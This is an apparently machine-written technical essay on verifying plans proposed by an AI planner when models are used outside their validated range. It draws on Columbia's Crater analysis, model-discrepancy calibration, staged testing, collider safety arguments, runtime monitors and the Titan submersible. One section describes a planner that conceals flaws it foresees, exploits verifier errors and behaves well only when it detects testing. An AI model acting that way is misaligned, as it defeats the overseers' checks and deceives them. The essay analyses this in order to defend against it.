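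When there are too many designs to test them all, engineers can test the selection process. They repeatedly generate a fresh set of candidates and test only the one the model ranks highest. About 300 such trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the process fails at most 1 per cent of the time. Testing random designs instead would take about 30,000 tests without a failure to give the same assurance for a search over 100 candidates.

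Ma and Zhao compared this with conformal prediction. They calibrated a lower limit on random candidates so that the true value should fall below it at most 20 per cent of the time. For candidates that the model selected, the true value fell below the limit up to 99 per cent of the time. Limits based on tests of selected candidates failed at most 15 per cent of the time. These experiments used machine-learning settings, so a physical plan would need its own trials. The results of such trials apply only to the model and type of search tested, so engineers have to repeat the trials after retraining the model.

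Fresh tests can bring back the optimiser's curse if engineers choose the winner by its test result. If ten equally strong brackets go through a test whose error has a standard deviation of 2 MPa, the best result will be about 3 MPa too high on average. Engineers can remove this bias by testing the winner again and using only the new result. Testing has more serious limits. Some plans are too dangerous to test, and showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

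### A planner that knows the model is wrong

None of this requires the planner to know that the model is wrong. Selection alone can produce something that looks like deliberate concealment. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. He tested each new variant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. Only variants that happened to behave this way could both pass the test and spread, so this happened even though the programs had no intentions.

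A capable planner might knowingly propose a plan that will fail in reality but pass the verifier. It could have a better model of its own that predicts this, and not mention the problem. It would not need to search 100,000 designs to find such a plan, so the number of designs searched gives no useful bound on the risk.

Statistical tests give weaker assurance against such a planner because they are reliable only if future plans resemble the tested ones. A planner that can tell when people are testing it could behave well then and differently later, so 300 successful trials would not show that the next plan is safe. Measuring the actual plan gives stronger evidence, but a device that works in the laboratory can still fail after a year of use or in untested conditions.

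A proven limit on the model's error holds for every plan inside the regime, whatever the planner knows, and so do bounds from conservation of energy and mass. If the planner may be hiding something, the verifier should rely on these limits wherever it can and treat a good record in past tests only as supporting evidence.

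## Refusing, redesigning or testing a plan that leaves the regime

When a plan leaves the regime, the verifier's proof stops being evidence about it, but that doesn't mean the plan is dangerous. Somebody still has to decide what to do with it. Take the plan to hang a 30 kg load from a spring that its maker tested only up to 10 cm, with 40 cm of clearance above a glass table. There are four options:

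- Refuse the plan and leave the load on the floor.
- Ask the planner for a version inside the regime. Three of the same springs side by side would share the load and stretch only 9.8 cm.
- Add a margin. F = kx predicts a stretch of 29.4 cm, so the verifier could allow for 20 per cent more, which still leaves nearly 5 cm above the glass.
- Widen the regime by experiment. Someone can pull a spare spring to 30 cm over a box of sand and see whether it yields.

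Redesign is usually the best option when it is available, because the proof then applies in full, and here it requires only two more springs. But each new version gives the planner another chance to find a fault in the model, so it should count towards the limit on attempts.

Refusing a plan makes sense when it could cause large or permanent harm and waiting is fairly safe. Refusal is a poor default when doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose a reactor is overheating and has a 1 per cent chance of exploding in each hour, and a planner proposes an untested way to cool it. If the plan were tested for two days first, there would be a 38 per cent chance of an explosion during that time, which may well be worse than the risk in the plan.

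An experiment makes sense when the plan is valuable and a failed test would do little damage. Whether people can undo the result matters a great deal. For example, they can destroy a new chemical after testing it in a sealed tank, but they can't recover it from a river.

Adding a margin is the easiest option and usually the weakest. Nobody has measured how this spring behaves beyond 10 cm, so there is no evidence for the 20 per cent figure.

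### Columbia and the Crater model

In January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers assessed the damage while Columbia was in orbit.

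Boeing's engineers used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. With the densities and the strength of the tile collected into one number C, it reads:

p = C × (L/d)^0.45 × d × (V − V*)^(2/3)

Here p is the depth, L and d are the debris's length and diameter, V is its speed towards the tile, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. For debris of a given shape and speed, the depth is proportional to d. The table compares the range that tests supported with the values in the Columbia analysis.

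| Quantity | Supported range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 |

So the foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test pieces, which matches the Board's best estimate. The larger of Boeing's two early size estimates, 1,920 cubic inches, would make it 640 times. The foam's shape, density and speed were within range, so a checker that looked only at those would have approved using Crater.

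Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate more than three inches in places where the tile was less than two inches thick, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in the tests with small pieces, and because the formula ignored a tough layer at the bottom of each tile. Their report called the program "designed to be conservative". Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who had studied the risk of tile damage in 1990, objected that they had based this on very few samples. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agrees that Crater is conservative within its validated limits, but says that its precision outside them is unknown.

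The fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels, rather than in the tiles. Engineers had a similar formula for these panels, which they had checked in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It predicted that debris would break through at impact angles above 15 degrees. One of the 15 possible impacts they considered was on a panel, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that the panel would survive. Some of them were uncomfortable with this step, but nobody did another analysis.

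During the investigation, a test team fired foam at a carbon panel in a simulated wing, and the foam left a gaping hole. James Oberg, a former Mission Control operator who reported on the test for Today, writes that investigators found no record that anyone at NASA had tested foam against these panels before. The engineers had noted that the flight condition was "significantly outside the test database". Oberg adds that later tests confirmed the engineers' predictions for the tiles.

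The engineers had assumed that damage to both the tiles and the wing edge would be milder than the formula predicted. This seems to have been right for the tiles, but it was disastrously wrong for the wing edge. The small tests gave them no way to tell the two cases apart, because a model that errs on the safe side inside its regime can err in either direction outside it.

A formula can overestimate damage in every test and still underestimate it for larger debris. Suppose a formula predicts that debris of size s makes a hole of depth 2s, while the true depth is s². At size 1, the formula predicts a depth of 2 and the true depth is 1, so the formula looks very cautious. Every test up to size 1 would show it overestimating the damage. At size 2, both depths are 4, but at size 4 the formula predicts 8 and the true depth is 16.

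Photographs of the wing could have replaced some of this guesswork. The engineers wanted images of Columbia in orbit, and Rodney Rocha, the chief engineer for the heat shield, asked a manager by email whether there was a request for the crew to inspect the left wing, but he never received an answer. At a meeting two days later, the head of the mission management team said there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. People who believe they can't respond to damage have little reason to look for it, so it helps to work out the responses before the plan starts.

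### Correcting a model with its past errors

Statisticians have a more careful way to set a margin, which is to estimate the model's error as a function of the conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the standard method in 2001 and illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. In a simple form it says:

measurement = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

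Here x stands for the conditions, and θ for an unknown constant in the model, such as a stiffness. The model discrepancy, δ(x), is the difference between reality and the model. The method describes δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves that narrows near the data.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tested this on an invented machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is a straight line, y = θx. The true law is slightly curved because of friction:

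y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) gives the results of fitting the line, without a discrepancy term, to noisy measurements between x = 0.1 and x = 4. The table extends the fitted lines to x = 6, where the true value is 3.00. The standard deviation reflects only uncertainty about the slope.

| Measurements | Fitted slope | Prediction at x = 6 | Standard deviation | Distance from the truth |
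|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 3.37 | 0.17 | 2.1 standard deviations |
| 31 | 0.570 | 3.42 | 0.10 | 4.1 standard deviations |
| 91 | 0.571 | 3.43 | 0.07 | 5.9 standard deviations |

More data reduced the prediction's stated uncertainty without making it more accurate. Inside the tested range, the line based on 91 measurements is off by at most about 0.12. Outside it, the line is too high by 0.43 at x = 6, and at x = 20 it gives 11.4 when the true value is 6.5. The line is slightly too low below about x = 2.8 and too high above it, so anyone who checked it only at low effort would wrongly expect it to be too low at high effort.

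Adding the discrepancy term fixes the predictions inside the measured range, and they improve with more data. It helps much less outside that range. At x = 6 the prediction is still acceptable, but extra measurements don't improve it because they all lie below x = 4. At larger x the prediction gets worse.

The reason is that the data can't separate the model from its error. Slopes of 0.65 and 0.5 both fit the true curve perfectly with the right δ, which at x = 4 is −0.43 for the first slope and +0.17 for the second. Both combinations agree with every possible measurement in the range. Far beyond the data, the Gaussian process returns to an average correction of zero, which leaves only the line. At x = 20, the two lines predict 13 and 10, but the true value is 6.5.

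O'Hagan got better results by including some knowledge of friction. He required the discrepancy δ to start at zero with zero slope and then decrease as effort increases. But *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) points out that such conditions on the slope are not easy to obtain. Extrapolation also requires knowing how the error behaves beyond the data, and that knowledge is missing when a planner proposes something new.

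Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, split the discrepancy between a model and reality into the part that would remain if the model's constants had their true values and the part caused by wrong values. They applied this method to the mirrors in machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and report accurate predictions at temperatures far above those in the data.

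However, the method requires the user to assume an average for the remaining discrepancy over some part of the tested range, and the default is zero. The true average is zero in one of the paper's simulated examples, so the method does well there. For the machine with friction, the same default over the range from 0 to 4 would give a slope of about 0.57, well below the true 0.65. The mirror result is encouraging, but a verifier would need a reason to believe the assumption in each new case.

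The lecture slides *Model Discrepancy* recommend keeping the parts of a model that people trust, such as conservation laws, and putting the uncertainty into the parts they don't. This seems the most useful approach for a verifier. For the spring, the verifier would keep conservation of energy and treat the force beyond 10 cm as unknown. A margin can then be sound outside the regime, but only because it relies on physics that still holds there. Error bands from robust control must also rely on physics that still holds outside the regime.

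### Testing in stages

If the plan is worth an experiment, the safest way to widen the regime is to take small steps and write down the predictions before each one. Suppose engineers hang increasing loads from a spare spring over a box of sand. They decide in advance to stop if the stretch differs by more than 3 per cent from what F = kx predicts, or if the spring doesn't return to its original length once unloaded.

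| Load | Predicted stretch | Measured stretch | Error | Extra length after unloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 kg | 11 cm | 11.1 cm | 0.9% | None |
| 12.2 kg | 12 cm | 12.2 cm | 1.7% | None |
| 13.3 kg | 13 cm | 13.5 cm | 3.8% | 1 mm |

They stop at 13 cm, well short of the planned 29.4 cm. Nothing has broken, but they are less confident in the formula. If other springs of the same type behave the same way, they can extend the recorded regime to 12 cm with an error of 2 per cent. The error was already visibly growing in the first two steps, so the size of each error is worth recording, not only whether the test passed.

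Writing the prediction down first matters because people easily explain a result once they have seen it. The stopping rule has to come first for a similar reason. T2 Laboratories carried on after unexpected heat in its early batches, and by then it had a product to sell. A rule to stop after any unexplained heat would have been easier to obey if the owners had agreed to it before they built the plant.

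Each step also has to be small enough for the test site to contain a failure. This limits how fast testing can go, and it rules out testing for some plans, because the dangerous step may have no small version.

Small tests can also miss effects that depend on size. Doubling every dimension of a steel tower makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the area to carry that weight, so the stress from its own weight doubles. A model at one-hundredth scale has one-hundredth of the full-size tower's stress and would stand up even if the full-size tower could not. Heat behaves in a similar way, as T2's one-litre reactor showed. A week in the laboratory also reveals little about ten years of corrosion.

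A calculation can sometimes correct for size. For the tower, engineers can load the small model with extra weights until its stress matches that of the full-size version. This works only for effects they know about, so at least one stage should be close to full size, with all the parts in place.

Columbia illustrates the last point. The tests behind Crater fired debris at single tiles, while the shuttle carried tiles in groups. A tile rests on the wing over its whole area, whereas bolts hold each of the wing's carbon panels only at its corners, with empty space behind it, so a panel can bend when something hits it. When the investigators fired foam at fibreglass copies of the panels, the impact shifted neighbouring pieces of the wing relative to each other and opened gaps. Today reports that nobody had predicted this.

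It also helps to test the model's predictions about events less dangerous than the one people fear. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests comparing a risk model's predictions for smaller, more common accidents with what has happened. A model of a chemical plant might predict one explosion in ten thousand years and two minor leaks a year. Nobody can check the first figure directly, but if the plant has twenty leaks a year, the model is wrong about something and there is no reason to trust its figure for explosions.

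### When the planner offers its own theory

A capable planner might respond to the warning by proposing new physics. Suppose engineers expect the spring to yield between 12 and 20 cm, because springs of similar steel do. The planner replies that it has a better theory of how the atoms in this wire slide past one another, and that this theory predicts the spring will not yield until 35 cm.

The planner could be right. Ord and colleagues recall that Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age from its temperature and how fast heat flows through rock, and got 20 to 40 million years. Physicists did not yet know about radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth. An AI system that proposed an extra source of heat would have contradicted one of the leading physicists of the time, but a measurement of the heat from radioactive minerals would have supported the proposal.

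The verifier should first check whether the new theory reproduces the existing data. This check is necessary but proves little, because countless theories agree up to 10 cm and differ beyond it. An experiment is more useful if the two theories predict clearly different results. Here that experiment is simple, because someone can pull a spare spring until it yields.

Some arithmetic shows how much such a test is worth. Suppose the verifier gives the planner's theory a 1 per cent chance of being right. If the theory is right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the spring yields between 34 and 36 cm. If it is wrong, there is a 1 per cent chance of this happening anyway. When the spring yields at 35 cm, the probability that the theory is right rises to

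0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 49 per cent

A second success, with a thicker wire for which the theory predicts a different yield point, would raise it to about 99 per cent if the chances are the same. Success with a vaguer prediction is much weaker evidence. If the theory had predicted only that the spring would yield "somewhere beyond 15 cm", and half of similar springs do that, the first success would have raised 1 per cent to about 2.

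Even 99 per cent is far from the one-in-ten-thousand standard in Dalrymple's sample specification. But by then the verifier may no longer need the theory, which has already helped by suggesting what to test. If enough springs from the same batch have held at 30 cm, the verifier can use those measurements as a new validity condition without settling why they held.

The planner should not choose the test, because it may propose only experiments that its theory will pass. People or a separate program should choose from all the experiments it has identified in which its theory and the accepted one predict different results. They should prefer tests close to the conditions in the plan and to the quantity that decides whether the plan is safe, because a theory that correctly predicts an alloy's colour may still be wrong about its strength.

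Sometimes the theories differ only under conditions that are too dangerous to test. The verifier should then refuse to rely on the new theory. But if a theory predicts more danger, the verifier can act on it before testing it. For example, if the planner claims that the spring will yield at 8 cm, the verifier can lower its limit at once and test the claim afterwards, because if the claim is wrong, the verifier will only have rejected some useful plans.

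### Experiments that could be the disaster

For a few plans, even the first test might be catastrophic. Scientists building the first atomic bomb considered whether its heat could make nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who called this the "ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk it.

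No small-scale test could settle the question, so they relied on calculation. Three scientists from the bomb project summarised the results in a report in 1946, a year after the first explosion. It contains several layers of argument:

1. A hot region of air loses energy as radiation faster than fusion can supply it, at any temperature, so the reaction dies out.
2. To reach the necessary temperature, a bomb would have to be far larger than any then under consideration.
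3. Even with such a bomb, electrons would pass energy to light by colliding with it, which would increase the losses further.

In a 1991 interview, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that a colleague had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible", according to a transcript quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314. Bethe considered the matter closed. The three layers do make the conclusion stronger, though the same scientists wrote them all and used much of the same physics in each. In 1954, the Castle Bravo test showed that bomb designers could still get a nuclear calculation badly wrong.

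Some people similarly feared that collisions at the LHC, a particle collider, might create a tiny black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth. They also feared strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into the same kind of matter.

The main reply is the cosmic-ray argument, that collisions this energetic already happen in nature. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates that about 6 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth over 4 billion years. The LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in ten years, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of 600,000 decades of LHC operation. The Sun has undergone about 7 billion. If one decade of the LHC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a planet, the Earth would almost certainly have been destroyed long ago.

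The argument is attractive because it needs no theory of black holes or strangelets, but it still makes assumptions. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) notes that the comparison relies on special relativity, which experiments have confirmed for particles at similar speeds.

A more serious gap is that the debris from a cosmic-ray collision flies on at great speed and might pass straight through the Earth, while the LHC collides particles head-on, so some products could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano addressed this gap for black holes in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). White dwarfs and neutron stars are so dense that they would stop even fast-moving black holes. If such black holes existed and could destroy the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed these stars, which astronomers still observe.

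That was only the last of their arguments. The LHC could make black holes only if gravity were much stronger than expected at tiny distances. To be dangerous, those black holes would also have to fail to evaporate, contrary to what several theories predict, and yet lose their electric charge. The paper concludes that there is no basis for concern on any timescale shorter than the Earth's natural lifetime.

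*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, observes that CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, changed its main argument from black holes evaporating in its 2003 report to cosmic rays in its 2008 report. The newer argument seems better because it depends more on observation. But the analysis also notes that the 2008 report was more confident than Giddings and Mangano had been, and that a CERN committee then described the report as "proof", a word that obscures the assumptions in the argument.

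### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues ask what to conclude from a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the actual risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

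P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, the risk would hardly have changed.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably not too pessimistic. One study of medical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The rate may be lower in physics, but safety arguments can be long, and each step can contain an error. An analysis of strangelets for the RHIC, an earlier American collider, took about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent.

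The safety case for that collider did have a gap, which nobody fixed until the machine had been running for five years. It used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if most planets were destroyed. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected for this effect with a model of when planets form and still got a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, so the safety case's conclusion held despite the flaw.

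Physicists' strongest reply to Ord and colleagues uses this point. The formula needs the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument, which nobody knows, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. Evidence from cosmic rays and dense stars lowers that chance, since those stars would still exist even if the theory of black holes were mistaken. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano went much further in a talk and spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure must assume that the argument is right, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. The same work quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who wrote in a different context that a low risk estimate means little if its assumptions are much less certain than the estimate itself.

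Ord and colleagues accept that layered arguments help. As with a second model, the benefit depends on how many flaws the arguments share. A second, equally reliable argument cuts the risk from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ if the flaws are unrelated, but only to 10⁻⁷ if one flaw in ten affects both. They thought the LHC's safety report needed further assessment, with help from specialists outside physics. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this does not settle the dispute, because a one-in-a-million risk would almost always have led to the same outcome.

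Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though an argument that dropping a pencil is safe might be flawed. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, they say, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should accept a report's figure of 10⁻⁹, the overall estimate is still about 10⁻⁷.

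The formula applies to a verifier. A formal proof shows that the chance of harm is zero within the world model, so the whole risk comes from flaws in the argument. Ord and colleagues divide these into errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. If the chances of error are 1 in a million for the theory, 1 in 100 for the model and 1 in 1,000 for the calculations, the total chance of a flaw is about 1.1 per cent. A perfect proof checker removes the calculation errors, which lowers the total to about 1.0 per cent.

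The chance of harm given a flaw also depends on who proposed the plan. For a collider that physicists designed to study particles, a mistake in the safety report would most likely be harmless. But a planner that has searched through many plans may have selected this one because of the mistake. If the chance of harm given a flaw is then 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk is 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit in Dalrymple's specification. To approve such a plan, the verifier would need a second safety argument, written by different people and sharing as few assumptions as possible with the first. For a plan that could kill everyone, even a risk of one in ten thousand is far too high, and the verifier should refuse it unless something very similar has already happened many times in nature.

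## Checking the model against measurements while the plan runs

Proofs and tests done in advance can miss a mechanism nobody thought of, but measurements may reveal its effects once the plan is running. If a model predicts that a vehicle's brakes will slow it at a certain rate, a speed sensor can show within a fraction of a second whether they do. A model monitor compares predictions with measurements throughout the plan and switches to a safe fallback when a comparison fails. Somebody has to decide which comparisons to make and work out what passing them proves.

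### From a proof to a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the safety proof itself. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds m litres and currently contains x. A controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, at least once every ε seconds. The method has five steps:

1. Write the model as a loop. The controller chooses a flow, the water level changes at that rate for up to ε seconds, and the loop repeats.
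2. Prove the model safe. The tank never overflows if the controller never chooses a flow above (m − x)/ε.
3. State the monitor's question in logic: is there any run of the model that leads from the last measured state to the current one?
4. Use a theorem prover to turn this question into plain arithmetic, with no loops or differential equations left in it.
5. While the system runs, put each new pair of measurements into the formula. If the formula is false, start the fallback.

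For the tank, with x₀ as the last measured level, x₁ as the current one and t as the time between them, the formula is

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε, and x₁ = x₀ + f × t, and x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 8, and the controller acts at least every 4 seconds. It may choose an inflow of up to 0.5 litres per second. At that maximum rate, the tank should contain 9 litres after two seconds. If the sensor shows 8.6, the check fails, perhaps because of a leak or a sticking valve. A real monitor would allow some difference between the prediction and the reading, since the model ignores small effects in the pipes.

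Most of the computation happens in step 4, before the plan starts. During the plan, the computer only has to evaluate the formula, so it can keep up with a fast system.

The formula can fail while the tank is still far from full. A simpler check that tests only whether the level is below 10 litres would not raise an alarm until the tank was already overflowing.

### What a passed check guarantees

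If the tank starts in a safe state and every check passes, the proof covers every step so far, so the tank is safe at the latest measurement. It will also stay safe for as long as it keeps behaving like the model. This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The sensors measure every quantity that the model says can change, or the monitor can infer it from the others.
- Each sensor's error stays within a known bound.
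- The checks are never more than a stated time apart.
- Between checks, the real system departs from the model by at most a known amount.

Without the last assumption, the monitor can still detect a departure when it takes a measurement, but it can't rule out harm between measurements, and the fallback is no longer guaranteed to work.

The same method produces two more monitors that act before a command takes effect. The controller monitor rejects any command that the proof doesn't allow. The prediction monitor checks whether a bounded error in the model could cause harm before the next check. Suppose the real inflow can exceed the chosen inflow by 0.1 litres per second. Choosing 0.5 could then bring the tank to 10.4 litres after 4 seconds, so the prediction monitor would allow at most 0.4.

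Recovering from a bad command is much easier than recovering from a wrong model of the physics. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a fallback can recover from a bad command, because the system can discard the command before it reaches the valves. Their theorem for a failed model is weaker. It covers a fallback that starts from the last measurement that passed, before the system departed from the model, and it assumes that the model's equations hold from then on. A real monitor raises the alarm only after the departure, and the equations may still be wrong.

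The monitor is also software and could have bugs. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this in *VeriPhy* by producing the controller and its monitors as machine code with a chain of proofs, and they tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not establish that the physical model is right, so the monitors check it while the plan runs.

### A vehicle with weak brakes

Suppose a vehicle's model predicts that braking will decelerate the vehicle by at least 5 m/s². The monitor measures the vehicle's speed every 0.1 seconds, so each measurement during braking should be at least 0.5 m/s lower than the last. The vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 50 metres away when it starts to brake. The first two measurements differ by only 0.3 m/s, so the check fails.

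The vehicle still hits the wall even though the monitor has worked perfectly. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a). From 20 m/s, that is 40 metres at the predicted 5 m/s², but about 67 metres at the actual 3 m/s². The wall is 50 metres away, so the vehicle reaches it at 10 m/s. Its fallback is to brake, which it is already doing, and the proof that braking is a safe fallback relied on the predicted deceleration.

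A fallback therefore needs a justification that does not depend on the part of the model being monitored. An escape lane filled with gravel would stop the vehicle without using its brakes. Another option is to design the fallback for much weaker brakes. If the vehicle had approached at 17 m/s, it could have stopped in about 48 metres even with a deceleration of 3 m/s².

A plan should also test an assumption before depending on it. The car could have pressed its brakes briefly 100 metres from the wall, which would have revealed that they were weak while there was still room to stop.

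### Slow drift

The monitor needs a looser threshold when its sensors are imperfect. If each speed measurement can be off by 0.05 m/s, the difference between two can be off by 0.1 m/s, so the monitor has to accept any measured fall of at least 0.4 m/s. A vehicle that slows at only 4 m/s² can then pass every check, although it needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40.

Such a monitor can miss errors, and these add up. Mitsch and Platzer show that if each measurement can be off by Δ, the real value after n steps can be up to 2Δ(n + 1) from the model's prediction. For the vehicle, that is 5.1 m/s after five seconds.

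Their remedy is to track a range of possible true values. At each measurement, the monitor moves the range forward using the model, then keeps only the part that agrees with the measurement. If nothing is left, the model has failed. For the vehicle that slows at 4 m/s², the speed departs from the model's prediction by another 0.1 m/s each step, and sensor errors can account for at most 0.2 m/s in total, so the monitor is certain to detect the problem by the third step, 0.3 seconds after braking starts.

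Mitsch and Platzer also simulated their monitors. When the sensors were perfect, the monitors classified every step correctly. In the water tank with imperfect sensors, 94 per cent of the steps that the monitor passed fitted the model. The monitor raised false alarms on 7 per cent of the steps that fitted the model.

False alarms pressure people to loosen the threshold. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would stop the plan three or four times an hour. Using a longer history of measurements can reduce false alarms without hiding drift, but it delays detection of sudden changes.

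### Continuing after the model fails

Stopping is not always possible or safe, so some methods let a system continue after its model has failed. Justified speculative control, a method for systems that learn by trial and error, applies its safety check only while the measurements fit the model. When they stop fitting, the system continues without a safety guarantee.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, aim to preserve a safety guarantee by starting with several models, each with its own controller and proof. The system drops any model that the measurements contradict and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones.

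For the vehicle, the candidate models might be brakes that give exactly 3, 5 or 7 m/s². At 20 m/s, the vehicle would first have to stay at least 67 metres from any obstacle, which is its stopping distance with the weakest brakes. If a gentle test then showed that full braking would give 5 m/s², it could drop the other two models and come within 40 metres. One version of the method chooses actions that will rule out models, because more actions are allowed when fewer models remain.

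People can prepare the extra models in advance with what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates. Such an update changes the equations, the controller and the proof together. If it lowers the braking deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², for instance, it also raises the required distance from v²/10 to v²/6, and the theorem prover checks the revised proof.

Using several candidate models improves on using one, but it works only if one of the candidates is accurate. If the brakes give 2 m/s², the measurements will eliminate all three models, and the 67 metres will be too short because the vehicle needs 100 to stop. Adding more candidates helps until no action is safe under all of them. The method could also drop a model too early. For example, a test on a dry road would rule out weak braking even if the vehicle were about to reach ice.

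### A neural network at the wheel

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this kind of monitoring to a simulated car. A neural network drives the car behind another on a single-lane road and can brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The paper uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following certain distance rules never hits the one in front, even if that car brakes as hard as it can, and derives from the proof a check on each of the network's choices.

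They tested two ways of using the check. One replaced any unsafe choice with a fallback. The other, justified speculative control, chose the safe action the network rated highest. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs in which the car in front made an emergency stop. Every run began in a state from which the car could still avoid a crash.

| Controller | Runs that ended in a crash |
|---|---|
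| Neural network alone | 99.6% |
| Network with a fallback | 0% |
| Network limited to safe actions | 0% |

The network had rarely experienced emergency stops in training, so it hadn't learned to leave enough room for them.

The physics monitor did less well. The simulator departed from the proven model so often that the monitor would have switched off justified speculative control's protection in most situations. The team relaxed the monitor to check only whether the car was in a state from which, according to the model, it could still avoid a crash. They also had to widen the permitted speed range, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside it.

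The simulator's default setting for commands caused some of the disagreement. Under that setting, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond by accelerating to 15 m/s. The team changed the setting and trained a new network, but other differences remained.

The team then trained a second network with frequent emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs, yet a formal analysis found 11,059 regions of possible situations in which it chose an unsafe action. When the team simulated an example from each region with the front car braking, they got 8,713 crashes. In 40 of those situations, the car crashed even if it braked at once, although the proof had ruled this out. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used shorter time steps, so they were caused by simulator error rather than a flaw in the proof.

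The zero crash rates are good evidence for the check on the network's choices. They don't show that the relaxed monitor would catch a failure of the physics, because the monitor no longer tests whether the car moves as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that people should revise the model. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the monitor instead because they thought the simulator was at fault, and the written specification supported them. They couldn't justify this with a real car, because any disagreement would mean the model or the sensors were wrong.

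### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded while diving to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Most deep-diving submersibles have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. The company OceanGate had built Titan's from a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026), OceanGate never checked that the finished cylinder matched its design values. It therefore didn't know how many dives the hull could survive.

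OceanGate tried to compensate with two monitoring systems. Strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed, and staff analysed the data after each dive. Acoustic sensors monitored the hull for sounds of damage and were supposed to give the crew enough warning to surface.

A warning came 11 months before the accident, when people heard a loud bang at the end of dive 80 on 15 July 2022. An engineer at the US National Transportation Safety Board testified that the strain gauges and acoustic sensors both recorded it (Fortune, 2024). The strain readings changed on later dives, as the same engineer explained in Good Morning America's *NTSB engineer says Titan submersible's carbon-fiber hull showed 'anomalies'*.

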